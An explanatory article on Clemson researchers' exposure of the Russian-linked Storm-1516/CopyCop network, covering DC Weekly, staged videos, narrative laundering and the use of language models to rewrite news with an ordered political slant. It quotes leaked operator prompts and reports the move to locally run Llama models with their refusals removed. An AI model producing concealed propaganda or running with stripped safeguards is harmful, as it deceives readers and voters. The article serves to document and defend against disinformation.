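# Patrick Warren on Storm-1516, John Mark Dougan and AI-rewritten fake news sites

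## Who is Patrick Warren, and what did his team uncover?

Patrick Warren is a professor of economics at Clemson University in South Carolina. He and Darren Linvill, a professor of communication, direct the university's Media Forensics Hub, which studies online deception. In December 2023 the two published a report on a Russian-linked influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to shape what the public believes). The people behind it circulated staged videos in which supposed witnesses told invented stories, mostly damaging to Ukraine. They then got those stories onto news sites, including a fake Washington outlet called DC Weekly.

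DC Weekly became the best-known part of the case because in September 2023 its operators switched from copying other outlets' articles to rewriting them with a large language model. This is an AI system trained on text, and it can write, translate and rewrite articles on instruction. The Clemson team had downloaded almost the whole archive of the site before exposing it, so it had a record of a real propaganda outlet before and after it started using AI. Earlier research on AI propaganda had mostly relied on laboratory and survey experiments.

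The operation continued after its exposure. Euronews (2026) reported that investigators have since identified it in several election campaigns, including in the US and Germany. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) quotes an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation that called it the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war. That is a journalist's description, not a measurement, but it suggests how prominent the operation has become.

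### Warren and the Media Forensics Hub

Warren earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 2008. According to Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub* page, he studies how organisations such as firms, bureaucracies, political parties and armies deal with the information around them. Propaganda outlets fit that list fairly well, and much of the Clemson work applies an economist's questions to them, such as how much they produce and how new technology affects their costs.

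Warren began working with Linvill in 2017, and the two went on to expose more than 3 million tweets by Russian trolls, meaning accounts with fake personas or the people who run them. By December 2018, according to an NPR story on WCBU (2018), they were combing through 9 million tweets from accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that interfered in the 2016 US presidential election. About two thirds were not in English, including more than 5.5 million in Russian and over 115,000 in German.

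The Hub opened in May 2020. Two years later the Knight Foundation gave it $3.8 million, which Clemson matched, and the money paid for four more faculty members in psychology, communication, marketing and computer science. Russia is only one of its subjects. Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub Reports* also lists work on Iranian trolls posing as supporters of Scottish independence, a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI, and several Chinese campaigns. When South Carolina Public Radio (2022) visited Warren's office a month into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he was collecting fake fact-checks. These claimed to debunk enemy propaganda, but the clips they showed had flames or markings so crude that their makers evidently wanted viewers to see through them.

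Almost all of this is joint work. Linvill is the first author of the December 2023 report, and Warren is the first of eighteen authors on its sequel. The sequel came out of an investigation class that the Hub runs for students every semester, according to Clemson University's *Creative Inquiry* page. In Clemson University's article *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, Linvill said that DC Weekly looked like "beta testing for the future of disinformation". Warren said in the same article that readers can no longer recognise a fake outlet by its look and feel, as they once could, so they should stick to sources with a history and journalistic standards.

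### DC Weekly as a reader met it

In October 2023 a false story spread that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) traced the story through African and Russian news sites and found only one outlet with an apparently American audience, DC Weekly, that had carried it.

DC Weekly looked like a right-leaning Washington news outlet with a modern layout, a steady flow of stories and a full staff. Creating this appearance had taken little effort. The logo was a stock drawing of the US Capitol with the site's name laid over it, and the design was an off-the-shelf theme for WordPress, the common software for building websites. The operators claimed on the "About Us" page that DC Weekly had started more than 20 years earlier as a weekly paper, but no such paper existed. The web address had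 hosted news-related sites since at least 2017, went inactive in late 2018, and came back in April 2021 with the site that the Clemson researchers studied. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, rated all 17 sentences of the "About Us" page as AI-written, but such detectors make mistakes, so the nonexistent newspaper is better evidence of fraud.

The site listed seventeen journalists, several with thousands of articles to their names, but none appears to be real. "Jessica Devlin", the supposed author of the Cartier story, had a long biography that described her as an acclaimed reporter from the world's trouble spots, but Linvill and Warren could find no trace of her outside DC Weekly. Her portrait was a photograph of Judy Batalion, a successful author. The operators also used it for a second invented reporter, "Mandy Lewis". For "Tina Morris", presented as a relentless crime reporter, they used a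 picture of a German IT professional who appears to be a man.

The profile of "Nina Foster" used the face of Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch journalist whom pro-Russian sources often cite. The profile of "Paul Martin" used the face of George Eliason, an American who reportedly lives in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine and writes for pro-Russian outlets. The profiles also had working links to van den Ende's email address and Eliason's X account, which someone who had stolen their faces to hide behind would be unlikely to include. As one of several possible explanations, Linvill and Warren suggest that the two may have appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site, and that whoever revised it failed to remove every trace. This fits with the banner at the top of the site, which still had a link marked "Russian News" as late as October 2023.

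By mid-November 2023 DC Weekly had published more than 40,000 stories, and its operators had taken all but the planted ones from elsewhere. The first, in April 2021, came from Reuters. A CNN feed followed, then the Daily Mail and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From late 2021 the operators drew mainly on RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and published about 400 stories a week for over a year. On 20 September 2023 they began using AI to rewrite articles, most of them from Fox News.

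The copied stories hid DC Weekly's purpose, which would have been obvious if the site had published only scandals about Ukraine. Among tens of thousands of ordinary stories, Linvill and Warren found twelve that were wholly invented. Each had first surfaced as a video and then on African, Arabic or other foreign sites. They call this process narrative laundering, which means passing a false story through a chain of outlets so that readers cannot see where it began. The first stage, placement, is the initial posting. The second, layering, is repetition by seemingly independent sources, and the third, integration, is uptake by credible outlets and real users. DC Weekly served the last stage. Its operators could not persuade a respectable American newspaper to print the Cartier story, so they built a site that resembled one.

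### John Mark Dougan, and who noticed him first

Linvill and Warren traced the site's early hosting and registration records to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy and conspiracy theorist who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan has since worked there as a self-described independent journalist, covering the invasion of Ukraine from the Russian side. He has said he owns several of the later sites but denies that they belong to a Russian influence operation.

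Kyle Ehmke, a threat-intelligence researcher, had already pointed out links between DC Weekly and Dougan's other websites in a series of Twitter threads, and the Clemson team credits him in a footnote. The Italian news site Open had also debunked the Cartier story before the team published, showing on 7 October 2023 that the woman in the video lived in St Petersburg. The December report added the connection between these findings, showing that a dozen stories had taken the same route to the same site.

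Knowing who owned a website does not establish who wrote the stories, paid for the videos or chose the targets. That requires attribution, a judgement about who runs an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. In 2023 Linvill and Warren said only that the network was affiliated with Russia and that DC Weekly had "likely links" to the Russian government.

### From the first story to the Hungarian election

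The main dates are these:

- **31 August 2023.** DC Weekly runs the earliest of the twelve stories, an invented accusation against Britain's Prince Andrew.
- **20 September 2023.** The site's operators switch from copying articles to rewriting them with AI.
- **December 2023.** Linvill and Warren publish their report on the 15th. The BBC, working with the Hub, publishes an investigation the same month into a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts.
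- **7 March 2024.** The New York Times reports on a group of successor sites.
- **17 April 2024.** The name Storm-1516 appears in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024).
- **9 May 2024.** The security company Recorded Future describes a network of sites that it calls CopyCop, in Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024).
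- **October 2024.** The second Clemson report, by Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024), *Writers of the Storm*, ties the campaign to a Russian organisation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice.
- **1 April 2025.** In the journal PNAS Nexus, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compare DC Weekly before and after the switch. Output and range of topics grew, with no significant loss of persuasiveness. Linvill and Warren are co-authors.
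- **10 April 2026.** Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *Hungary for more?*, describe false stories about Péter Magyar, the Hungarian opposition leader. Magyar won the election anyway, as Defense One (2026) noted.

### The sites that came after

After the December report, the invented stories moved to Clear Story News, a site that had existed since October 2023, and new outlets followed. The New York Times named them in a story that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted as *Spate of mock news sites with Russian ties pop up in US*. The websites of the Chicago Chronicle and the New York News Daily both date from 18 January 2024. The Miami Chronicle went up on 26 February, with a tagline that claimed it had delivered "the Florida News since 1937". Within days it carried a crude fake recording of Victoria Nuland, then a senior US diplomat. All the outlets ran on WordPress and looked much alike.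 Warren told the newspaper that AI and other digital tools had "made this even easier to do" and let the operators target their content more closely.

Recorded Future found more sites by looking at how the operators counted their visitors. Pages on the Miami Chronicle loaded a small script that reported each visit to a server running Matomo, a free analytics program. The server's address contained the name Falcon Eye, also the name of a security firm that Linvill and Warren had linked to Dougan. Matomo gives every website it tracks a number, so the analysts sent the server requests with one number after another and found that it accepted 1 to 12. They then matched the numbers to web addresses. DC Weekly was number 1, Clear Story News was 2 and the Miami Chronicle was 3. After them came a French site and several with names such as the British Chronicle, the Boston Times and the Chicago Crier.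 Number 12 was a discussion forum. The New York News Daily and the Chicago Chronicle were not on the list, although Recorded Future treats the New York News Daily as part of the network, so the list gives only a minimum.

By March 2024 the sites had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's. The analysts also found an imitation of the BBC's website on the same infrastructure. An archived copy from January 2024 contains an attack on Mike Wendling, one of the BBC journalists who had exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. The network kept growing, and by June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had connected Dougan to 167 websites posing as local American news, according to an NPR report on WYSU (2024).

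### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Storm-1516 and CopyCop started out as labels for different things. Microsoft described Storm-1516 by its method, in which a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist tells a false story on a purpose-built video channel, seemingly unconnected websites report it, and Americans eventually repeat it without knowing the source. Warren and colleagues use the name for this campaign of stories. CopyCop is Recorded Future's name for a set of websites, which its analysts grouped by their shared servers, security certificates and invented staff.

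Storm-1516 and CopyCop overlap heavily. DC Weekly and the Miami Chronicle appear in both companies' accounts, and both names trace back to the same Clemson report. Recorded Future credits Clemson researchers with first identifying CopyCop, while Warren and colleagues write that their Hub was the first to publicly identify what Microsoft then called Storm-1516. Many later writers treat the two as one. They also disagree about what Storm-1516 is. Defense One calls it a group, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian troll farm behind fake story about supposed Harris hit and run* calls it a troll farm, though the name began as a label for a pattern of behaviour, not for a known office and staff.

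CopyCop sites and Storm-1516 stories can also exist without each other. Most articles on CopyCop sites were ordinary news that a language model had rewritten with a slant, with no staged video behind them. A Storm-1516 story could reach a large audience through Nigerian news sites, Russian state media and influencers on X whether or not one of Dougan's sites picked it up. The number of fake websites is therefore a poor measure of how far the invented stories spread, and high video view counts are not evidence that many people read the AI-written articles.

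## How did the sites use AI to rewrite the news, and what did it change?

DC Weekly's operators needed a constant supply of ordinary news to surround their invented stories, and for more than two years they copied it. In June 2021, when all the copied stories came from RT, they began replacing every "RT.com" with "DCWeekly.org". After they added The Gateway Pundit as a source late that year, they did the same with its address. Linvill and Warren think software made the swaps.

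Replacing the address left many other clues to the source. Gateway Pundit articles often mention the site's founder, Jim Hoft, and after the swap he appeared as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft" and even "the founder of DCWeekly". Some of the copied items were advertisements offering discounts arranged with "sites like Gateway Pundit". A regular reader of right-wing news could have guessed the source, and anyone else could have found it by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

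### What the researchers noticed

On 20 September 2023 a new kind of story appeared, and soon there were over a hundred a day. Searches for their sentences found no matches. The stories were about 200 words long, with an introduction and a closing summary. Most used the same images as a Fox News story from the same day, and Wack and colleagues found that the facts, people and quotations matched too. Someone was evidently feeding Fox News articles into a program that reworded them.

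Some of the articles contained prompt leaks, passages in which the language model repeats or comments on its instructions, which confirmed that AI had rewritten them. A story of 3 October about an execution in Florida ended with an assurance that it contained no mention of Fox News, "as per the given instructions", which revealed the source the instruction was meant to hide. An article of 20 September about Senator Tammy Baldwin closed with the words "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model", followed by a disclaimer on behalf of Fox News. Language models often misidentify themselves, so the note is better evidence that AI rewrote the article than that the model was GPT-3.

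Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of the stories contained a leak. In CXOTalk's *How AI-Driven Disinformation Works (and How to Stop It)*, a June 2024 interview with both researchers, Warren called the leaks a drawback of scale. Operators who publish this much have to proofread a lot, and these didn't. Because leaks are so rare, the main evidence for AI rewriting is the matching images, facts and dates across thousands of articles. The leaks mainly show what the operators wanted.

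### Choosing, slanting and translating

Three articles ended with a "Score Explanation", and in each the model had scored the story 75 for importance. The three stories were about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, a threat to police officers, and Republican hopes for the 2024 congressional elections. Linvill and Warren conclude that the operators used the model to pick which Fox News stories to rewrite. This would have kept out items that made sense only on Fox, such as stories about its presenters.

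That reading is reasonable, but three notes are weak evidence for it. All three come from articles the operators published, so nobody knows what score a story needed or whether a low score kept any story off the site. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may only have helped a human editor.

The evidence for deliberate slanting is much stronger. When Fox News reported Republican complaints that the Senate had relaxed its dress code for Senator John Fetterman, the DC Weekly version added a line: "It seems like the rules only apply to some and not others." It ended with a note that the revised article had a cynical tone, as instructed. Other leaks showed that the model had been told to be critical of US support for Ukraine and cynical about the US government and NATO. It was also told to present Republicans, Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis favourably, and Democrats, Joe Biden, "big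 corporations" and "big pharma" unfavourably.

The operators seem to have attached these instructions to every story. Dozens of articles about the Israel-Hamas war contain cynical asides about corporations and drug companies. One includes a model-generated comment that these topics were "not directly relevant to this specific news article".

The rewrites were especially bad on the first day. A weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee: Profiting off Fear and Misery", an absurd headline that also named the source. A light piece about whether opposites attract became an exposé of the "hidden agenda" of relationship studies, and a report on a 9/11 ceremony became "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance". Linvill and Warren suggest that these failures may have led the operators to add the scoring step.

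Sometimes the model did not follow its instructions. An article of 19 October about explosions in Ukraine ended with a note that it was neutral and "does not follow the biased preferences mentioned in the initial instructions". Several other articles had notes that described them as impartial but did not mention any instructions. In those cases the model may have left out bias it was told to add, or the operators may not have asked for any.

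The site also used the model to translate articles. Its "About Us" page claimed to have native-speaking translators from Russian and Ukrainian, but articles from RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, appeared in English with notes showing that they were machine translations. Others had images whose Russian file names led back to the original pages. The site may have started using AI for translation before September, since a story from 2 May 2023 looks like a shortened version of a Dutch article by Sonja van den Ende published the same day. If AI produced that story, the earlier period was not entirely free of AI, though one example would hardly affect a comparison of thousands of articles.

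### Did AI increase the output?

Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren based their before-and-after comparison on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, before the public exposure in December. The sequence of automatically assigned ID numbers suggested that few posts were missing from their archive.

After the operators adopted AI, daily output was 2.4 times its level in the busier months before a two-month lull. The operators had cut back sharply during the lull, so Wack and colleagues left it out of the baseline to avoid making the increase look larger. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a sudden jump at a cut-off date, and found a significant one. That result may depend heavily on the weeks just before the cut-off, when output was unusually low, so the 2.4 figure is probably the more reliable measure of the increase.

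It is less clear how much of the increase AI caused. Copying and pasting was already automatic, so the model can't have saved much labour on each article. Wack and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that AI gave the operators more source material. Before the switch, they relied on a few outlets that already had the right slant. Afterwards, they could add that slant to mainstream articles or translate Russian ones. But they could already copy Fox News word for word in August, so some of the growth may have come from a decision to publish more. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

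The abstract also describes the result as larger quantities of "disinformation". The count covers every post, and nearly all were rewritten news, some heavily slanted and some not at all. It does not measure how many false stories the operators invented.

### Did the site cover more topics?

To measure breadth, the researchers used a standard technique called Latent Dirichlet Allocation. It sorts words that tend to occur together into topics and then estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They fitted one model to each period, with 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of every article:

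H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the article that belongs to a topic, and the sum runs over all 28 topics. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, evidently by mistake.) An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0. If 90% of an article is about the war in Ukraine and 10% is about American politics, then in natural logarithms H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33. With an 80/20 split, H rises to 0.50. The maximum is 3.33, for an article spread evenly over all the topics.

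Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. The researchers describe this as "almost twice" as high, but it is about 1.55 times as high. They repeated the calculation with other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48, and entropy was always lower before the switch.

The bigger problem is that they use the average entropy of individual articles to conclude that DC Weekly covered a more diverse array of topics, when that average only shows how mixed a typical article is. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would have an average entropy of 0 even though it covers 28 topics. A site on which every article is half about Ukraine and half about American politics would score 0.69 and cover only two. To measure variety across the site, one would add up the topic shares of all its articles and then calculate the entropy of the total.

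Article length could also have affected the result. The rewrites were short, and this type of model tends to spread its estimate over more topics when it has less text to work with. DC Weekly may well have become more varied, since its operators were drawing on different and broader sources, but the entropy figures are weak evidence of that.

A second test looked at particular subjects. The researchers gave each article to a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, along with a statement such as "The text mentions guns." The model returned a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the statement was true. These are the average scores that Wack and colleagues report for June 2023, before the switch, and October 2023, after it:

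| Subject | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The figures are not shares of articles, so the first row doesn't mean that 69% of the October stories mentioned guns. Hamas attacked Israel that October, which would have increased coverage of weapons and killing on almost any news site. The researchers controlled for how strongly each article concerned Israel or Ukraine, and still found sizeable increases in coverage of guns and crime.

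This still doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the change in source. The operators switched from The Gateway Pundit to Fox News when they began using AI, and two outlets can differ a good deal in how much crime they report. Comparing the rewrites with the Fox News originals, and with the Fox News stories the operators passed over, would show how much the model contributed. Wack and colleagues say the change in topics may have been an unintended consequence of adopting AI.

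### Were the rewritten articles as persuasive?

The survey experiment avoids some of these problems by holding the subject fixed. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each period, all mentioning Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and agreed on the main claim of each. They recruited 892 American adults through the survey platform Prolific, then dropped eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880. After reading, participants rated how much they agreed with the claim, from 1 to 5, and how credible they found the website.

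The DC Weekly survey largely follows the design of an earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, they compared articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns with articles that GPT-3 wrote for the experiment, and concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. The DC Weekly survey instead tested AI text that a real operation had chosen to publish.

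Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their claims. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their credibility ratings were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513). If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

The non-significant result doesn't prove that the AI-written and copied articles were equally credible, but it is fairly precise. The published numbers imply a margin of error of about 0.036 either way, so a credibility gap of more than 5 points in 100 is unlikely for these articles. Ten articles per period is a small sample, though, and the margin doesn't account for how results might differ with another ten. Inexpensive rewrites by a 2023 model did about as well as the copied articles, which came from people who write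 persuasive political copy for a living at outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit.

Dolan (2025), *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, quotes the study's lead author, Morgan Wack, as saying that the results "do not apply to alternative campaigns run in other contexts". Wack also suspects that the results understate AI's effect on propaganda, but that is a guess about operations the team did not study.

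### What the later sites did with AI

The successor sites worked in much the same way. Recorded Future found leaked instructions on them that closely match DC Weekly's, including the hostility towards "big corporations" and "big pharma". The later version added Russia and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to those to be presented favourably. Two unrelated groups are very unlikely to have come up with such a peculiar list, so the leaks also help to link the sites.

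The operators had begun to write separate instructions for different sources. More than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics, all drawn from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, contained a prompt for "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Each site seemed to upload articles automatically every 60 minutes, which helps explain how the network published so many.

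The operators registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses between 10 and 12 May 2024, just after Recorded Future published these findings. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that they filled these sites with more than 1,000 invented journalists, whose AI-written biographies reused phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". Rewritten articles appeared within 24 hours of the originals. They contained fewer leaks than before, but over 250 headlines included the words "Special Report" and a meaningless two-digit number, probably left over from the model's output.

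As of early June 2024, Recorded Future had seen "little to no amplification" of the AI-written articles on social media, except for those on one French site. Material that people had probably made by hand, often with a video, did significantly better. This is an important limit on the PNAS Nexus findings. Survey participants found the rewritten articles persuasive, but few people seem to have shared such articles outside the survey.

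By 2025 the operators had probably stopped relying on OpenAI. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that they were running versions of Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable model, on their own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped to fund. Other people had modified these versions to remove the model's built-in refusals. The evidence is indirect. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored Llama. A French television interview showed code on his screen for running such models locally. An article from February 2025 accidentally included model output giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, roughly what one would expect from a Llama model of that generation.

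By running their own model, the operators would have avoided the refusals that appeared on DC Weekly in 2023, and no AI company could close their account. But they were no more careful than before, and there were new leaks. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and some of these leaks show the model failing to return its answer properly as JSON, a structured format that software can read. This suggests that a program was meant to collect and post the text without anyone checking it.

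AI also made it easier to add languages, and in 2025 the network started sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. By September, Recorded Future had counted over 300 new websites that year. Most of them may have done little more than republish news. That was true of 29 out of 35 sites aimed at Americans. The other six had carried the network's own invented material or been mentioned on social media.

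### What Warren has said about AI

Linvill and Warren ended their December 2023 report with the sentence "DC Weekly is a beta test of what is to come." They argued that social media had allowed propagandists to create fake people, and that AI and other digital tools now allowed them to create fake organisations, including whole publications. The network's growth since then has largely confirmed their prediction.

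Warren said in the CXOTalk interview that AI helps propagandists translate false stories quickly and put them on many sites at once. He said it also helps them target readers with different versions of the same message. He thought that defenders could use the same abilities. If a propagandist has a model reword one message a thousand times, a researcher can have a model reduce those versions to their common core and see that they belong together. He said that for every advantage AI gives the attacker "there is a mirrored advantage that it offers the defensive player", provided that someone invests in it.

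Recorded Future's analysts used generative AI extensively to work through the articles on the 120 new sites. But recognising a campaign is only part of defending against it, and the operators had set up those sites within days of being exposed. Warren also cited work by Wack on how slowly fact-checks appear. As he remembered the figures, a fact-check takes three or four times as long to come out as a false claim takes to reach about 75% of its eventual spread.

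Warren worried most about how common the technology had become. He said that every disinformation actor he had come across, including small-time fraudsters, was using language models, and he expected more groups without state backing to get involved in the 2024 US election.

Yet a few months after that election, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, an article for the website Lawfare, attributed Storm-1516's success mainly to influencers with large followings and did not mention AI. They wrote that employing real people to spread disinformation had become cheaper than using bots and was possibly more effective.

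## How did staged videos become widely shared stories?

The rewritten news made DC Weekly look respectable, but its invented stories started as videos from accounts with almost no followers. Linvill and Warren compare the operation with a Soviet one to explain how such stories spread.

In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, planted a letter in The Patriot, an Indian newspaper it had created to spread pro-Soviet propaganda. The letter, supposedly from a respected American scientist, claimed that the AIDS virus came from the US biological warfare research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The KGB could then cite an Indian newspaper whenever it repeated the claim. The campaign's Russian codename was Operation Denver, but it is better known as Operation INFEKTION. Linvill and Warren cite a 2006 study in which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government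 laboratory, though the study doesn't show how many of them believed it because of the KGB.

The three stages of narrative laundering (placement, layering and integration) come from descriptions of money laundering. Earlier writers used the metaphor for stories that reached the mainstream without anyone directing them. Linvill and Warren follow later writers, who used it for a process that someone organises from start to finish. This is a stronger claim, since rumours often spread from obscure sites to popular accounts without any plan. Linvill and Warren's most detailed evidence of planning comes from the Cartier story.

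### The Cartier story, day by day

On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account posted a video of a Black woman with a West African accent who claimed to be a former intern at Cartier in New York. She said Olena Zelenska had become angry with her service and insisted that the shop fire her. She also said she had taken a copy of Zelenska's $1.1 million receipt as she left. The receipt appeared on screen just long enough for viewers to take a clear screenshot. The YouTube account was created in 2020 but had posted nothing else. The video supposedly came from the intern's own Instagram page, which was private by the time the story spread.

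On 2 October NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso, ran the story. Within hours at least four more African sites had published versions of it, all with the video as their only evidence. The first English version appeared on the website of The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, which listed it under "sponsored content". The label suggests that someone paid for the article but doesn't identify them. Anyone who followed a link from social media would have missed the label.

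DC Weekly published its version on 3 October. That day an X account called Woke Martin, which had never posted before that week, mentioned the story almost a dozen times in replies to right-leaning accounts. All 306 of its followers were empty accounts. Lord Bebo, an influencer it had replied to, posted a thread about the story the next day that got nearly 750,000 views.

Also on 4 October, an account called Megatron posted a version that got 10,000 reposts and over a million views. Over that day and the next, more than three dozen Russian news outlets ran the story as foreign news, citing The Nation, although the story probably began in Russia. The Russian embassy in London also linked to the Nigerian article.

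Western fact-checkers were examining the claim by 5 October. Two days later, the Italian site Open identified the "intern" as a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier. But users had already begun sharing the story, and on X alone they shared it well over 20,000 times in English.

The original video had only about 58,000 views on YouTube two months later, far fewer than Megatron's single post. It mainly gave other people something to cite. Linvill and Warren acknowledge that DC Weekly's contribution to each story is "impossible to measure with confidence". Megatron, the embassy and the Russian outlets all credited The Nation instead.

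### The other eleven stories

The other stories followed a similar route, usually starting on a newly active YouTube channel. Most of the performers appeared to be of African or Arab descent. Linvill and Warren think this made the videos more credible to African and Arab audiences and helped hide the Russian connection. The last story used a fake audio recording.

The table gives the date on which DC Weekly published each invented claim and the minimum number of English-language social media posts about it.

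| Date (2023) | Invented claim | Posts, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 August | Prince Andrew abused children in Ukraine | 40,000 |
| 20 September | NATO servicemen assaulted a Turkish-German woman | 250 |
| 3 October | Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier | 20,000 |
| 25 October | Ukraine planned to attack the German embassy in Kyiv and blame Russia | 160 |
| 30 October | Ukraine supplied weapons to Hamas | 6,000 |
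| 4 November | The murderer of two Swedish football fans had fought for Ukraine's Azov unit | 35 |
| 4 November | Zelenska's foundation trafficked children | 4,000 |
| 24 November | President Zelensky secretly owned two yachts | 40,000 |
| 29 November | The US Secret Service was preparing a refuge for Zelensky | 2,000 |
| 29 November | Ukraine agreed with Alexander Soros to bury toxic waste | 200 |
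| 1 December | An American non-profit harvested Ukrainian soldiers' organs | 25 |
| 8 December | A leaked call revealed what Zelensky really thought of his allies | 850 |

Linvill and Warren write that most of the stories got thousands of shares. But by their minimum counts, half had fewer than 1,000 posts, and the top three account for almost 90% of the total. The searches covered the month after each story first appeared, but the report came out on 15 December, so the last few stories had less time to spread. That may partly explain the very low count for the organ-harvesting story.

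Recency doesn't explain everything, because the yacht story was nearly as recent and spread very widely. A YouTube channel under the name Shahzad Nasir claimed that two associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts, Lucky Me and My Legacy, on his behalf for $75 million. The Islander, a site that Linvill and Warren list as Irish, ran the story on 21 November, followed by Senenews in Senegal on 23 November and DC Weekly on 24 November. One post on X that credited The Islander reached 4.2 million views, while the video had about 35,000 views.

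The three stages didn't always come in order, so they are more useful for describing what each outlet contributed than when it did so. DC Weekly ran the Secret Service story a day before any of the other outlets that Linvill and Warren list, and The Intel Drop, an Icelandic site, then used DC Weekly's exact headline. The fake American newspaper's supposed role was integration, but in this case it seems to have done layering by supplying the story to other sites.

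### From Ukraine to the Harris video

Warren and colleagues counted 52 stories between August 2023 and October 2024, an average of three or four a month. By the end of that period the operation had turned to the US presidential election. According to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), Russian operations struggled to adjust after Joe Biden left the race, and Storm-1516 began targeting Kamala Harris and her running mate Tim Walz in late August.

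The purpose changed less than it may seem. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, told the Associated Press that the Russian groups wanted to undermine anyone who "is supporting Ukraine in their policy". Linvill similarly called Ukraine the main issue for Russia in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

The best-known story of the campaign appeared on 2 September 2024. In the video, a young Black woman in a wheelchair, presented as Alicia Brown, said that Harris had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run accident in San Francisco in 2011. The story was attributed to a local television channel, KBSF-TV. *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm* (Swenson, 2024) lists the problems that social media users spotted almost at once. The channel didn't exist, and its website was about a week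 old and full of articles copied from real outlets. The X-rays came from online medical journals, and the website and the video spelled the woman's name differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Fake Russian news site falsely claimed Kamala Harris was in hit-and-run accident* reports that the site was registered to an address in Reykjavik.

KBSF-TV served the same purpose as DC Weekly had a year earlier, but the operators seem to have built it just for this story. The site was only days old, which apparently didn't matter, at least to people who saw the video on social media and never visited the site.

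Clemson had described the method in 2023, and Microsoft publicly linked the Harris video to Storm-1516 on 17 September 2024. On 23 September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russian actors were responsible for "staging" the video.

The Los Angeles Times credits Microsoft with finding that the Harris video received millions of views, but in Microsoft's report that figure is for another Storm-1516 video, which showed supposed Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally. Swenson also writes that people saw the Harris video millions of times, which may well be true, but doesn't give a source.

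More false stories followed before election day, including similar accusations against Walz and a video of someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump. NPR attributes both to Storm-1516.

### Was the woman an actor or a deepfake?

The evidence suggests that the Harris video shows a real performer, although some databases list it as a deepfake, meaning that AI generated or altered the person on screen. Microsoft describes an "on-screen actor" but doesn't say whether anyone paid her. Swenson reports that none of the content in Microsoft's report appeared to involve generative AI. An intelligence official used the video as an example of false content made without AI, according to The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election*.

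The video may still have been altered in smaller ways. ODNI put it in a category that covered both unsophisticated methods and the use of AI "to enhance rather than generate content". In October 2026, Linvill told NPR that real actors with AI-swapped faces were a hallmark of Storm-1516 videos. That describes the campaign in general and doesn't establish that anyone changed this woman's face. Without evidence of a swap, "staged video with an actor" is the accurate label.

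Swapping faces would make performers much harder to find than they were in the early videos. Open could expose the Cartier story because the supposed intern was a real woman whose life in Saint Petersburg could be traced.

In 2024 Watts thought AI had disappointed propagandists. He said many foreign groups had tried it and gone back to basic methods because it was "probably more time-consuming and not more effective". That was a reasonable reading of the Harris case, but the videos of 2026 look different.

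### Hungary, 2026

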